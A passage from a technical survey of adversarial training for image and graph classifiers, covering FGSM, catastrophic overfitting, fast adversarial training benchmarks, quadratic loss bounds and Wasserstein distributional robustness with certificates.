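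For w = (2, −1, 0.5), ε = 0.1 and y = 1, the worst ℓ∞ change is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which lowers the margin by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. The worst ℓ2 change is about (−0.087, 0.044, −0.022), mostly in the coordinate with the largest weight, and it lowers the margin by 0.1 × √5.25, or about 0.229.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, many tiny effects can add up. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image had a weight of size 0.01, a worst-case change of 8/255 to every value would lower the margin by 0.96, although each value would contribute only about 0.0003.

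The usual loss for such a classifier depends only on the margin, and rises as the margin falls. The worst-case loss is therefore

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*}\big),$$

and minimising it is exact adversarial training with no search at all. With more than two classes, each class has its own weights, and the gap between the right class and a wrong class i can fall by up to ε‖w<sub>y</sub> − w<sub>i</sub>‖\_\*. Nine such calculations settle whether any permitted change can alter the answer for a ten-class image.

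### From the linear model to FGSM

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel value, but close to a given image its loss is nearly linear in the change:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y).$$

The gradient now takes the place of w. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best change is δ = ε sign(∇<sub>x</sub>L), which is predicted to raise the loss by ε‖∇<sub>x</sub>L‖₁. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) describes training on FGSM examples as the first adversarial training method. By a simple count of passes through the network, this training takes twice as much computation as ordinary training.

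FGSM's prediction is accurate only if the gradient stays nearly constant across the ball. The leading error is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, and it grows with the square of ε. Suppose that moving a distance t in the FGSM direction changes the loss by 2t − 25t². The initial slope is 2, so FGSM predicts that a step of 0.1 will raise the loss by 0.2. But the loss peaks at t = 0.04, only 0.04 above its starting value, and after the full step it is 0.05 below that value. FGSM therefore misses the harder example near the peak and returns one that is easier than the original image. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it would turn back near the peak.

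### What happens during catastrophic overfitting

Plain FGSM training often works for a while and then fails within a single epoch. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. In three runs with different seeds, training collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. In one run, accuracy on held-out images under 10-step PGD dropped from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Accuracy under FGSM stayed high, so the collapse was not visible in the training metrics.

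Pan then saved the weights every 100 batches. Between the last healthy checkpoint and the first collapsed one, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the two were no longer aligned. Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the drop in robustness took about 75 batches. The cosine had started to fall 200 to 300 batches before the drop.

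A slightly stronger test than FGSM isn't enough to reveal the failure. Accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while accuracy under ten steps collapsed. Images that the network had classified with the smallest margins before the collapse tended to fail first, and 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median one.

Multi-step training has a milder problem called robust overfitting, in which accuracy on altered test images peaks and then slowly declines while the loss on altered training images keeps falling. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025), a network trained for 200 epochs was most robust at epoch 108. Stopping early avoids most of the damage because the decline is gradual.

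### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the training attack always takes a step of the same size, so the network can reduce its loss at the end of that step while leaving a region of high loss closer to the original image. PGD's shorter steps land in that region. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) call this epsilon overfitting in *SORA*. When they moved a collapsed network's test images by various distances in the FGSM direction, accuracy was very low at 2/255 but high again at 6/255.

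In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern that someone plants in training data so that a network associates it with a particular label. They argue that FGSM changes come to contain a weak pattern of this kind for each class, and that the network learns to read the label from it. This can happen because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the change. One of their networks ended training with 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under 10-step PGD.

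To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues added a term to the loss that pushes each change away from the average change for its class. The same kind of network then finished training with 33.99% accuracy under 10-step PGD. This is better evidence than a resemblance because they intervened on the supposed cause. But it doesn't rule out the first explanation, because the extra term also makes the changes more varied, which should help by itself if Teymourian and colleagues are right.

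Pan's explanation is that the training loss is nearly flat between robust and collapsed weights. Gradient descent follows the slope of that loss, so almost nothing pulls the weights back. Many training recipes keep a running average of the weights, and during the collapse the network with averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under 10-step PGD. Pan moved in small steps along the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM examples at each step. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, while robust accuracy lost 69–77% of its value on paths to collapsed weights.

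The three accounts probably conflict less than they appear to. If a network recognises a mark that FGSM leaves, its loss will be low at the points FGSM generates, and the training loss will not reflect the damage elsewhere. Pan's measurements explain fairly well why training doesn't undo the collapse, but less well why the collapse begins. The theory behind them assumes that random noise moves the weights with no preferred direction. Pan concedes that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, the source of most of the measurements, because the drift there is persistent and eventually moves the average too.

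### Random starts, noise and penalties

The earliest remedy was to vary where the step begins. FGSM-RS adds random noise of up to ε to each pixel value, computes the gradient there, takes the FGSM step and clips the result back into the ε-ball. N-FGSM draws noise from a wider range and omits the clipping. Other methods replace the noise with a more informative starting point. FGSM-PGI reuses perturbations from earlier epochs, which it must store, while LIET removes label information from the process, which is consistent with the backdoor explanation.

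Step-size control shortens the step where the linear approximation is poor, for example based on the size of each image's gradient. ZeroGrad instead drops the components of the step where the gradient is negligible, because the gradient's sign is unreliable there.

Other methods add a penalty to the loss to keep the linear approximation accurate. GradAlign penalises any difference in direction between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. This addresses the cause of FGSM's errors directly, but training is slow because it must differentiate through the gradients themselves. NuAT penalises the difference between the network's outputs on clean and altered images, measured over a whole batch with the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values).

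Pan combines such penalties with a reset. After each epoch, the procedure measures accuracy under 10-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best value, the procedure replaces the current weights with the averaged ones. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs without resets collapsed to below 8% accuracy under AutoAttack, while none of the four runs with resets collapsed.

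That comparison overstates the reset's effect, since the reset was triggered in only one of the four surviving runs. One seed that collapsed in the first set of runs survived in the second without a reset, so part of the difference is luck. A more convincing test changed only the threshold. With a threshold of eight points, the run finished at 50.61%. With ten points, it reset one epoch later, when the average was already contaminated, and finished at 7.94%. The reset doesn't rescue plain FGSM training, which reached only 38.34%.

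### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty fast adversarial training methods in one codebase to compare them under the same conditions. They trained each for 100 epochs with the same optimiser settings and no extra data, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a closely related network for Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs. Pan later followed the same protocol. The figures below are AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 8/255, with the standard deviation between seeds. The last column gives training time on CIFAR-10.

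| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 16.62% ± 0.54 | 14.87% ± 3.77 | 33 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 21.42% ± 2.24 | 16.33% ± 0.67 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 24.86% ± 0.46 | 18.79% ± 0.08 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 25.37% ± 0.14 | 17.87% ± 0.19 | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 14.41% ± 3.29 | 10.20% ± 0.44 | 49 |
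| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 26.29% ± 0.16 | 19.55% ± 0.11 | 44 |
| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 26.64% ± 0.13 | 19.88% ± 0.09 | 43 |
| Pan, penalties and resets | 50.45% ± 0.20 | 27.15% ± 0.04 | 20.47% ± 0.11 | 63 |
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 26.90% ± 0.17 | 19.77% ± 0.16 | 117 |

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. How far this holds depends on which PGD result is used for comparison. Plain PGD training scored 44.33% on CIFAR-10, well below several fast methods, but apparently without the weight averaging that those methods had. With averaging, PGD training scored higher than every one-step method in the original benchmark on both CIFAR sets, though by less than half a point. LIET was 0.11 points ahead on Tiny ImageNet, which is within the spread between seeds. These results suggest that the best one-step methods lose very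 little robustness and take somewhat under half the time, a smaller saving than one would expect from counting gradient computations.

Pan's version slightly outperforms multi-step training on the two harder datasets. This lead comes from the penalties, since those runs had no resets. Pan also tuned the strength of the penalties separately for each dataset, which may explain some of the half-point lead over LIET.

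The benchmark understates the danger of collapse because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images. A run that collapsed at epoch 20 could still contribute its earlier weights, which is how plain FGSM scored 37.28%. The spread between seeds often shows collapse more clearly. ELLE, a method that penalises nonlinearity in the loss, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three runs, consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. NuAT was reliable on CIFAR-10 but did worse than plain FGSM on the other two datasets.

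Memory can also be a problem. FGSM-PGI needed 18.57 GB on Tiny ImageNet, about four times as much as PGD training, because it stores perturbations.

### SORA's second-order step

A method that avoids collapse on CIFAR-10 may need new settings elsewhere, and searching for them uses up the time the method was meant to save. SORA, from Teymourian and colleagues, tries to avoid this search by estimating how fast the slope of the loss changes and adjusting the step accordingly.

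Write g for the gradient at the starting point, p for its signs, and g′ for the gradient after a trial step of α₀ along p. The slope along p is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ afterwards. If the slope changes at a constant rate, it reaches zero, and the loss peaks, at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha_0}{1-\dfrac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}}.$$

In the earlier example, where the loss changes by 2t − 25t², the slope is 2 at the start and 1 after a trial step of 0.02. The ratio is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, exactly where the loss peaks. If the slope hasn't fallen, there is no peak ahead, and the method takes the largest step it allows.

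Measuring g′ separately would cost another pass through the network. SORA gets it from the backward pass that updates the weights, and applies the result to the next batch:

1. Add random noise of up to ε to each image, and compute g and p there.
2. For each pixel value, draw a step at random between 0 and the current α\*, and move the value that far along p.
3. Update the weights on the altered images, and keep the gradient g′ that the same backward pass gives for the pixels.
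4. Blend the new ratio into a running average with a weight of 5%, and use this average to set α\* for later batches, up to a maximum of 2ε.

The formula is a rough guide because the actual steps vary in size and the ratio comes from earlier images and slightly older weights. Teymourian and colleagues argue that the collapse affects all images at once, so one estimate should be good enough for all of them. With their settings (α₀ = 0.02 and ε = 8/255), the step shrinks only if the slope falls by roughly a third or more. On CIFAR-10 this hardly ever happened after the first few batches, so SORA nearly always took the maximum step.

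The adjustment mattered on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. N-FGSM scored 1.90% and AAER, a penalty-based method, scored 1.89%. N-FGSM and AAER ran with settings from earlier work, which puts them at a disadvantage, but Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings and found none that worked on PathMNIST without a significant loss on other datasets such as CIFAR-10. SORA's lead over AAER was much smaller on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, where SORA scored 18.56% and AAER 17.18%.

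When Teymourian and colleagues removed the computed step size on PathMNIST, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random draw for each pixel value lowered it by only 0.21 points. Adapting the step to the curvature seems to matter far more than varying it at random, which counts slightly against the explanation that a lack of variety causes the collapse.

In one FGSM run, the cosine between the same two gradients began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. Since training computes both gradients anyway, any one-step method could monitor their cosine as an early warning with almost no extra computation.

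### A quadratic upper bound on the loss

One can also keep a weak attack and make the loss more pessimistic. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) does this with a bound that relies on the cross-entropy loss being a simple function of the network's class scores, even when the network itself is complicated.

Let z be the scores for the clean image, z′ the scores for the altered image, and p the probabilities that the network derives from z. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is p − y, where y now stands for a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A second-order expansion gives

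$$L(z')=L(z)+(z'-z)\cdot(p-y)+\tfrac12 (z'-z)^{\top}H\,(z'-z),$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between z and z′. For any vector v of length one, vᵀHv is the variance of v's entries when the class probabilities at that point serve as weights. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and two entries of a unit vector can differ by at most √2, so vᵀHv never exceeds ½. Hence

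$$L(z')\le L(z)+(z'-z)\cdot(p-y)+\tfrac14\|z'-z\|^2 .$$

Suppose there are two classes, the first is correct, and the clean scores are (2, 0), which give a loss of 0.13. If an attack changes the scores to (0.5, 1), the loss rises to 0.97, and the bound is 0.13 + 0.30 + 0.81 = 1.24. Training on the bound therefore penalises any large change in the scores, including those that do little harm to the answer.

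The bound assumes cross-entropy loss but nothing about the network. It applies to one altered image at a time, and that image still comes from an existing attack such as FGSM or PGD. If the attack misses the worst change in the ball, the bound for the image it found may be lower than the true worst-case loss. Bounds that hold over the whole threat set, such as interval bounds, require propagating the set itself through the network.

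You and Lee replaced the loss in nine training methods on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 45.17% to 47.00% for N-FGSM and from 48.33% to 49.91% for ten-step PGD, while training took 0.12 and 0.30 hours longer, respectively. Methods with a well-chosen starting point hardly benefited. FGSM-PGI, for example, went from 48.41% to 48.35%. FGSM-RS fell from 43.34% to 38.48%, which they attribute to the poor quality of its examples.

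The bound usually lowers clean accuracy as well. For ELLE-A, a version of ELLE, clean accuracy dropped from 82.14% to 77.60%. You and Lee therefore also tried switching gradually from the bound to the ordinary loss during training. With this switch, ELLE-A reached 80.96% clean accuracy and was as robust as with the bound alone, but most other methods lost some of the robustness they had gained.

### An exact attack on a linearised graph network

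Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. Each node has a list of features, such as the words in the paper, and each layer mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours, then multiplies the result by a weight matrix. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) derives a closed-form expression for the worst change to the features and uses it in a training method, SepAT, that runs no inner optimisation.

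Their derivation assumes that the attacker may alter the features of every node but none of the connections. It also ignores the ReLU step between layers, which sets negative values to zero. An L-layer network then reduces to matrix multiplication, and a change ΔX to the feature matrix alters the output by

$$\hat A^{L}\,\Delta X\,W,\qquad W=W^{(0)}W^{(1)}\cdots W^{(L-1)}.$$

Here Â describes the connections between nodes, scaled by each node's number of neighbours, and W is the product of all the weight matrices. The attacker wants to maximize the spectral norm of this output change. The spectral norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector of length one. The limit δ applies to the total Euclidean size of ΔX.

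The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms. Because of its scaling, Â has spectral norm 1. The spectral norm of W is its largest singular value σ₁, so the output can change by at most δσ₁. One choice of ΔX reaches this limit:

$$\Delta X^{*}=\delta\, v_1 w_1^{\top}.$$

The unit vector v₁ has an entry for each node proportional to the square root of the node's number of connections, including its connection to itself. Multiplying v₁ by Â leaves it unchanged. The vector w₁ is the top singular vector of W on the feature side, the direction in feature space that W stretches most. As with the linear classifier, the worst change lines up with the directions to which the model is most sensitive, so the graph determines how much to alter each node and the weights determine which features to alter.

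SepAT computes v₁ once. At each training step it updates w₁ with one round of power iteration, a method for finding a top singular vector that takes little compute, starting from the previous w₁. It then adds a penalty on how far the real network's outputs move when the features change by ΔX\* and by −ΔX\*. Both signs are necessary because ReLU responds differently to increases and decreases. Penalising σ₁ itself would not work, because shrinking all the weights would lower σ₁ but reduce the margins between classes as much as it reduces the effect of the attack.

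Mafi and colleagues tested SepAT on three citation networks with δ = 10, using whichever sign of the attack did more damage.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, SepAT | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, SepAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.7% | 82.2% | 16.0% | 41.3% |
| CiteSeer | 69.9% | 68.2% | 15.4% | 33.2% |
| PubMed | 78.1% | 75.9% | 40.6% | 42.6% |

The gains on Cora and CiteSeer are large, but they were measured against the same attack that SepAT uses in training. Mafi and colleagues did not test the SepAT networks against PGD, although 40-step PGD lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks more than the closed-form attack did on all four citation datasets. On PubMed, PGD lowered accuracy by 64.1 points and the closed-form attack by 43.7. They also did not compare SepAT with multi-step adversarial training. The baseline seems to depend heavily on the set-up. In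 another of their experiments, which split the data differently, the same attack at the same limit left an ordinarily trained Cora network with 65.4% accuracy instead of 16.0%.

Ignoring ReLU can also make a sensitive network appear completely insensitive. A two-layer network with first-layer weights (1, −1) and second-layer weights (1, 1) computes the absolute value of its input, so its output responds to any change from zero. The product of its weight matrices is 1 − 1 = 0, so without ReLU no change would have any effect. The linearised optimum is therefore not an upper bound on the damage to the real network, contrary to what Mafi and colleagues state.

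## Optimising each example under a distance penalty

PGD and the one-step methods give every input the same distance limit ε, regardless of how much moving that far raises the loss. Another approach subtracts a penalty for distance from the loss, so each input moves further only while the loss rises faster than the penalty. A large enough penalty makes the search so easy that ordinary gradient ascent provably finds the worst case. But a large penalty also keeps the changes small, and critics doubt that the proof covers any change large enough to matter.

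### The cost of moving data

The price is based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how much it costs to turn one distribution into another by moving probability around. A plan π specifies how much probability goes from each point x to each point v. The Wasserstein-2 distance uses the cheapest plan, with squared distance as the cost:

$$W_2(P,Q)^2=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,v)\sim\pi}\,\|v-x\|^2 .$$

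Suppose a dataset contains the points 0 and 1, and the target contains the points 1 and 2. Moving 0 to 2 and leaving 1 in place has an average transport cost of 2²/2 = 2. Moving both points by 1 has an average transport cost of only 1, so the distance is 1. With labelled data, researchers usually set the transport cost of changing a label to infinity, so only the inputs move. Unlike the KL limit in P-DRO, a limit on Wasserstein distance allows data to appear where there was none.

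A Wasserstein ball of radius δ contains every distribution within that distance of the data, so it limits only the average change across examples. Suppose a classifier misclassifies one image after a change of 4/255 and another after a change of 10/255. A fixed ball of radius 8/255 around each image rules out the second change. A Wasserstein-2 ball of the same radius allows both, because the average squared change, in units of 1/255, is (4² + 10²)/2 = 58, which is less than 8² = 64. The Wasserstein-∞ distance uses the largest change instead of the average, so it limits each image to the fixed ball again.

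This freedom makes a large difference to real networks. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, He and colleagues attacked leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with a version of PGD that shares one budget across all test images. At 8/255, average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack and 45.46% under the shared-budget attack. This result depended on a loss that ignores images the model already gets wrong. With cross-entropy, the attack wasted budget on those images and left accuracy at 61.32%, higher than under AutoAttack.

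### A separate problem for each point

Searching over whole distributions sounds much harder than searching over changes to one image. With a fixed penalty weight λ, it is no harder. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, based a training method on the following duality result, where P is the distribution of the data:

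$$\max_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(\theta,v,y)\big]-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}W_2(P,Q)^2\Big\}=\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{v}\big\{L(\theta,v,y)-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|v-x\|^2\big\}\Big].$$

The left side is a search for one worst distribution. The right side is a separate search at each data point, and moving every point to its own maximiser produces the worst distribution. The problem splits up because the loss and the distance penalty are both averages over points, and when the penalty's weight is fixed, moving one point doesn't change the best move for another.

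Under a hard limit δ, the points compete for one budget. The right price takes care of that competition. If φ<sub>λ</sub>(x) is the inner maximum on the right, then

$$\max_{W_2(P,Q)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L]=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\delta^2+\mathbb{E}_{P}[\varphi_\lambda(x)]\Big\}.$$

Notation for the penalty varies between papers. Sinha and colleagues multiply a general cost by γ, so λ = γ when the cost is half the squared distance. Their experiments use the full squared distance, which gives λ = 2γ. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) weights the squared distance by 1/(2γ), so λ = 1/γ and a larger γ allows larger moves. The λ in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) is half of the λ used here.

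### When the search is easy

The loss v²/2 in one dimension shows what the penalty does. Starting from x, the search maximises

$$\frac{v^2}{2}-\frac{\lambda}{2}(v-x)^2 .$$

The slope is v − λ(v − x), which is zero at v = λx/(λ − 1). The worst-case point is 1.1x when λ = 11, 2x when λ = 2, and 11x when λ = 1.1. At λ = 1 the squared terms cancel and leave xv − x²/2, which grows without limit in one direction unless x is zero. Below 1, the loss grows faster than the penalty, so there is no finite maximiser.

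Linear regression has a similar problem. A Wasserstein distance of order below 2 penalises a power of distance lower than the square, so the squared loss grows faster than the penalty and the worst-case loss is infinite. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) therefore excludes these orders.

For a general loss, let M be the maximum rate at which its gradient can change with distance. In the example, M = 1. The penalty curves the objective downwards at rate λ in every direction, while the loss can curve it upwards at a rate of at most M. If λ is greater than M, the objective is strongly concave, which means it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least λ − M. It then has a single peak, which gradient ascent approaches quickly. In the example with λ = 2, x = 1 and a step size of 0.5, gradient ascent moves from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and then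 1.875, halving the distance to the peak at 2 with each step.

### Training with the penalty

Sinha and colleagues call their method WRM. Each update has three steps.

1. Draw a training example x and start the search there, at v = x.
2. Repeatedly move v by a small multiple of ∇<sub>v</sub>L − λ(v − x). The first term raises the loss and the second pulls v back towards x, so there is no need for a projection.
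3. Update the weights on v as if it were an ordinary training example.

The last step is correct because the penalty doesn't depend on the weights. At the peak, the slope of φ<sub>λ</sub> with respect to θ is therefore the slope of the loss there. Sinha and colleagues used 15 search steps, and training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training. This is in line with other adversarial training methods, and the penalty does not make training faster than it is with PGD.

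The distance penalty allows a convergence proof. If λ is greater than M and the loss is also smooth in the weights, the average squared gradient of the robust objective falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√T over T updates, the same rate as ordinary training on nonconvex losses. If each search stops within ε of its maximum value, this adds a fixed error proportional to ε/(λ − M). As with GAS-DRO, the theorem guarantees only an approximately stationary point.

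The proof works because a small change in the weights moves the worst-case data only slightly. Each peak moves by at most a constant times the change in the weights, divided by λ − M. The xy game shows why this prevents cycling. If the player who controls y has a penalty of λ/2 · y², that player's best reply to x is y = x/λ. The other player's loss is then x²/(2λ), and gradient descent on this loss converges to the solution at zero. An attacker network has no such guarantee, since its loss need not be concave in its own weights.

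### A certificate for unseen data

The duality formula also gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because any λ gives a value at least as high as the minimum. With high probability, every distribution Q within distance δ of the true data distribution satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L]\ \le\ \frac{\lambda}{2}\delta^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi_\lambda(x_i)+\text{statistical error}.$$

Suppose the loss is v²/2, the only data point is x = 1, λ = 2, and we ignore statistical error. The search moves the point to 2, and φ is 2 − 1 = 1. For δ = 1, the bound is 1 + 1 = 2, which equals the loss at v = 2. For δ = 0.5, the bound is 1.25, while the true worst case is 1.125. The bound is tight when δ equals the distance the search moved the point, and somewhat loose otherwise.

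A bound on the average loss also limits the error rate. When a classifier gets an example wrong, it assigns the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. With a certificate of 0.07, the error rate therefore cannot be much above 10% under any permitted distribution.

The statistical error depends on how many different functions the network can represent. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical uses, and they left it out of their plotted certificates. Computing the bound on the test images themselves avoids this error, but the guarantee then covers only those images. That bound also holds when each image is moved by up to δ in ℓ2 distance, since the Wasserstein ball includes all such moves.

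The certificate also requires the true peak at every point. A search that stops at a lower peak underestimates φ, so the result may no longer be an upper bound.

### Experiments against FGSM and PGD training

On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues compared WRM with ordinary training, ℓ2 versions of one-step and iterated FGSM training, and PGD training. The network used ELU activations, a smooth alternative to ReLU. To make the methods comparable, they set the perturbation limit ε for the other adversarial methods to the root-mean-square distance that WRM moved its training images. All the networks had at least 99% accuracy on clean digits. The WRM network made the fewest errors under PGD attacks in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

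That result used a λ of about 0.74, at which the search objective was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Halving λ removed this property for more than 10% of the images and made the differences between the methods less clear. Compared with networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks at the larger training budget, WRM was better on clean images and under imperceptible attacks, but worse under large attacks, especially in the ℓ∞ norm.

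These results favour WRM only where changes are small, on a dataset that is easy by current standards. The tests also predate AutoAttack.

Sinha and colleagues also applied the penalty to reinforcement learning. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps, and training shifted each new state towards a worse one, with a penalty for the distance moved. When they doubled the pole's mass, the robust agent lasted 334.0 steps on average and an ordinary agent 150.1. Under stronger gravity, the figures were 398.5 and 189.8. They did not compare the robust agent with one trained by another robust method.

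### Small changes and smooth activations

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *MixTrain*, object that WRM's bound is useful only for very small changes, such as an ℓ2 limit of 0.1, and that the method cannot support ReLU networks. Sinha and colleagues largely agree that the bound is useful only for small changes, and describe WRM with a small λ as another heuristic.

The objection about ReLU applies to the guarantee. A ReLU network can compute the absolute value |v|, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so M is infinite. Starting from x = 0, the penalised objective |v| − λv²/2 has two equal peaks, at 1/λ and −1/λ, however large λ is. The algorithm still runs on ReLU networks, and Sinha and colleagues tested one on two-dimensional data. Its decision boundary moved outwards as intended but was lopsided, while an ELU network's boundary was symmetric.

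Smooth activations don't solve the problem of size. At the peak, the slope of the loss equals λ times the distance moved. If the slope never exceeds 5 and strong concavity requires λ = 100, no image can move further than 0.05, a tenth of the usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10. For large λ, the robust loss is approximately

$$\varphi_\lambda(x)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|^2 ,$$

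so the method mostly penalises steep slopes, and even this effect fades as λ grows.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that this is the normal situation for neural networks. M is very hard to compute, and known upper bounds on even a simpler quantity, how fast a network's output can change, reach about a million for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They also argue that a penalty large enough to guarantee concavity makes training close to ordinary training, and that useful values of λ are well below M. The MNIST results are consistent with this, since halving λ was enough to lose concavity on many images.

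Training with a smaller λ can still work if the search is good. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex in the weights, the searches' average shortfall increases the error of the final solution by at most the same amount. Neural networks don't satisfy that condition, but the researchers expect similar behaviour near a local minimum. Separate searches can also send two points to peaks that they could reach with less total distance if they swapped. Methods that learn a transport map try to prevent this. Cheng and colleagues add that the searches cover only the training points, so each new image needs its own search.

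### Fine-tuning against distributional attacks

Another drawback of a fixed λ is that it corresponds to a budget δ that may not be the one a user wants, as Bai, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They instead start from the budget and use a first-order approximation to divide it among the images.

Let g be the ℓ1 norm of an image's gradient, so that a step of size s in the FGSM direction raises the loss by about gs. The mean of s² may not exceed δ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best step for each image is

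$$s=\delta\,\frac{g}{\Upsilon},\qquad \Upsilon=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[g^2]} .$$

This is FGSM with larger steps for more sensitive images. If two images have gradient norms of 1 and 7, then Υ = 5, and a budget of 8/255 gives them steps of 1.6/255 and 11.2/255. The average predicted rise in loss is 40/255, compared with 32/255 if both move by 8/255. Under the penalty λ/2 · s², the best step is g/λ, so setting λ = Υ/δ gives the same steps. If λ is fixed, the corresponding budget changes during training because Υ does.

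The training attack repeats such steps 20 times with projection. Υ depends on the whole dataset, so Bai and colleagues estimate it from a random tenth of the training images before each batch and give the batch its share of the budget. By a simple count, this adds about 40% to the attack's gradient computations. Accuracy was up to seven points higher under this shortcut than under the full attack, so the model trains on a somewhat weaker worst case.

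They used the method to fine-tune five robust models from RobustBench for at most 20 epochs, with only the original CIFAR-10 images and a TRADES-style loss. They either reset the last layer and trained only that layer, or added slight noise to all the weights and trained the whole network. The table gives accuracy under 20-step attacks with a budget of 8/255, before and after fine-tuning.

| Original training | Clean | Fixed ball | Wasserstein-2 ball |
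|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no extra images | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Data filtering, no extra images | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Extra photographs | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

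Accuracy under the distributional attack rose for all five models. Accuracy under the fixed-ball attack rose only for the two models that had trained without extra data, and clean accuracy fell for all five. Bai and colleagues plausibly attribute the losses under the fixed-ball attack to fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset than the models originally used. They did not fine-tune the same models for equally long with ordinary TRADES, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the distributional attack rather than extra training.

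The table also shows the best of eight configurations for each model, and others did much worse. Training every layer of the 200-epoch synthetic-data model at the higher learning rate cut its accuracy under the distributional attack from 53.16% to below 20%.

### Tighter certificates

WRM's certificate requires a smooth loss and a large λ. An older alternative requires only a Lipschitz constant K, the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. If the data move by ε on average, the average loss rises by at most Kε. This bound holds for every distribution within Wasserstein-1 distance ε of the data. Wasserstein-1 uses plain distance instead of its square, so the bound covers more distributions than a Wasserstein-2 limit of the same size would. The usual estimate of K is the product of the most that each layer can stretch its input, and it tends to be far too high.

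Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) tighten this estimate for ReLU networks in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, and its slope in a region depends on which units are active there. Le, Dao and colleagues take the steepest slope over the regions that actually occur, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

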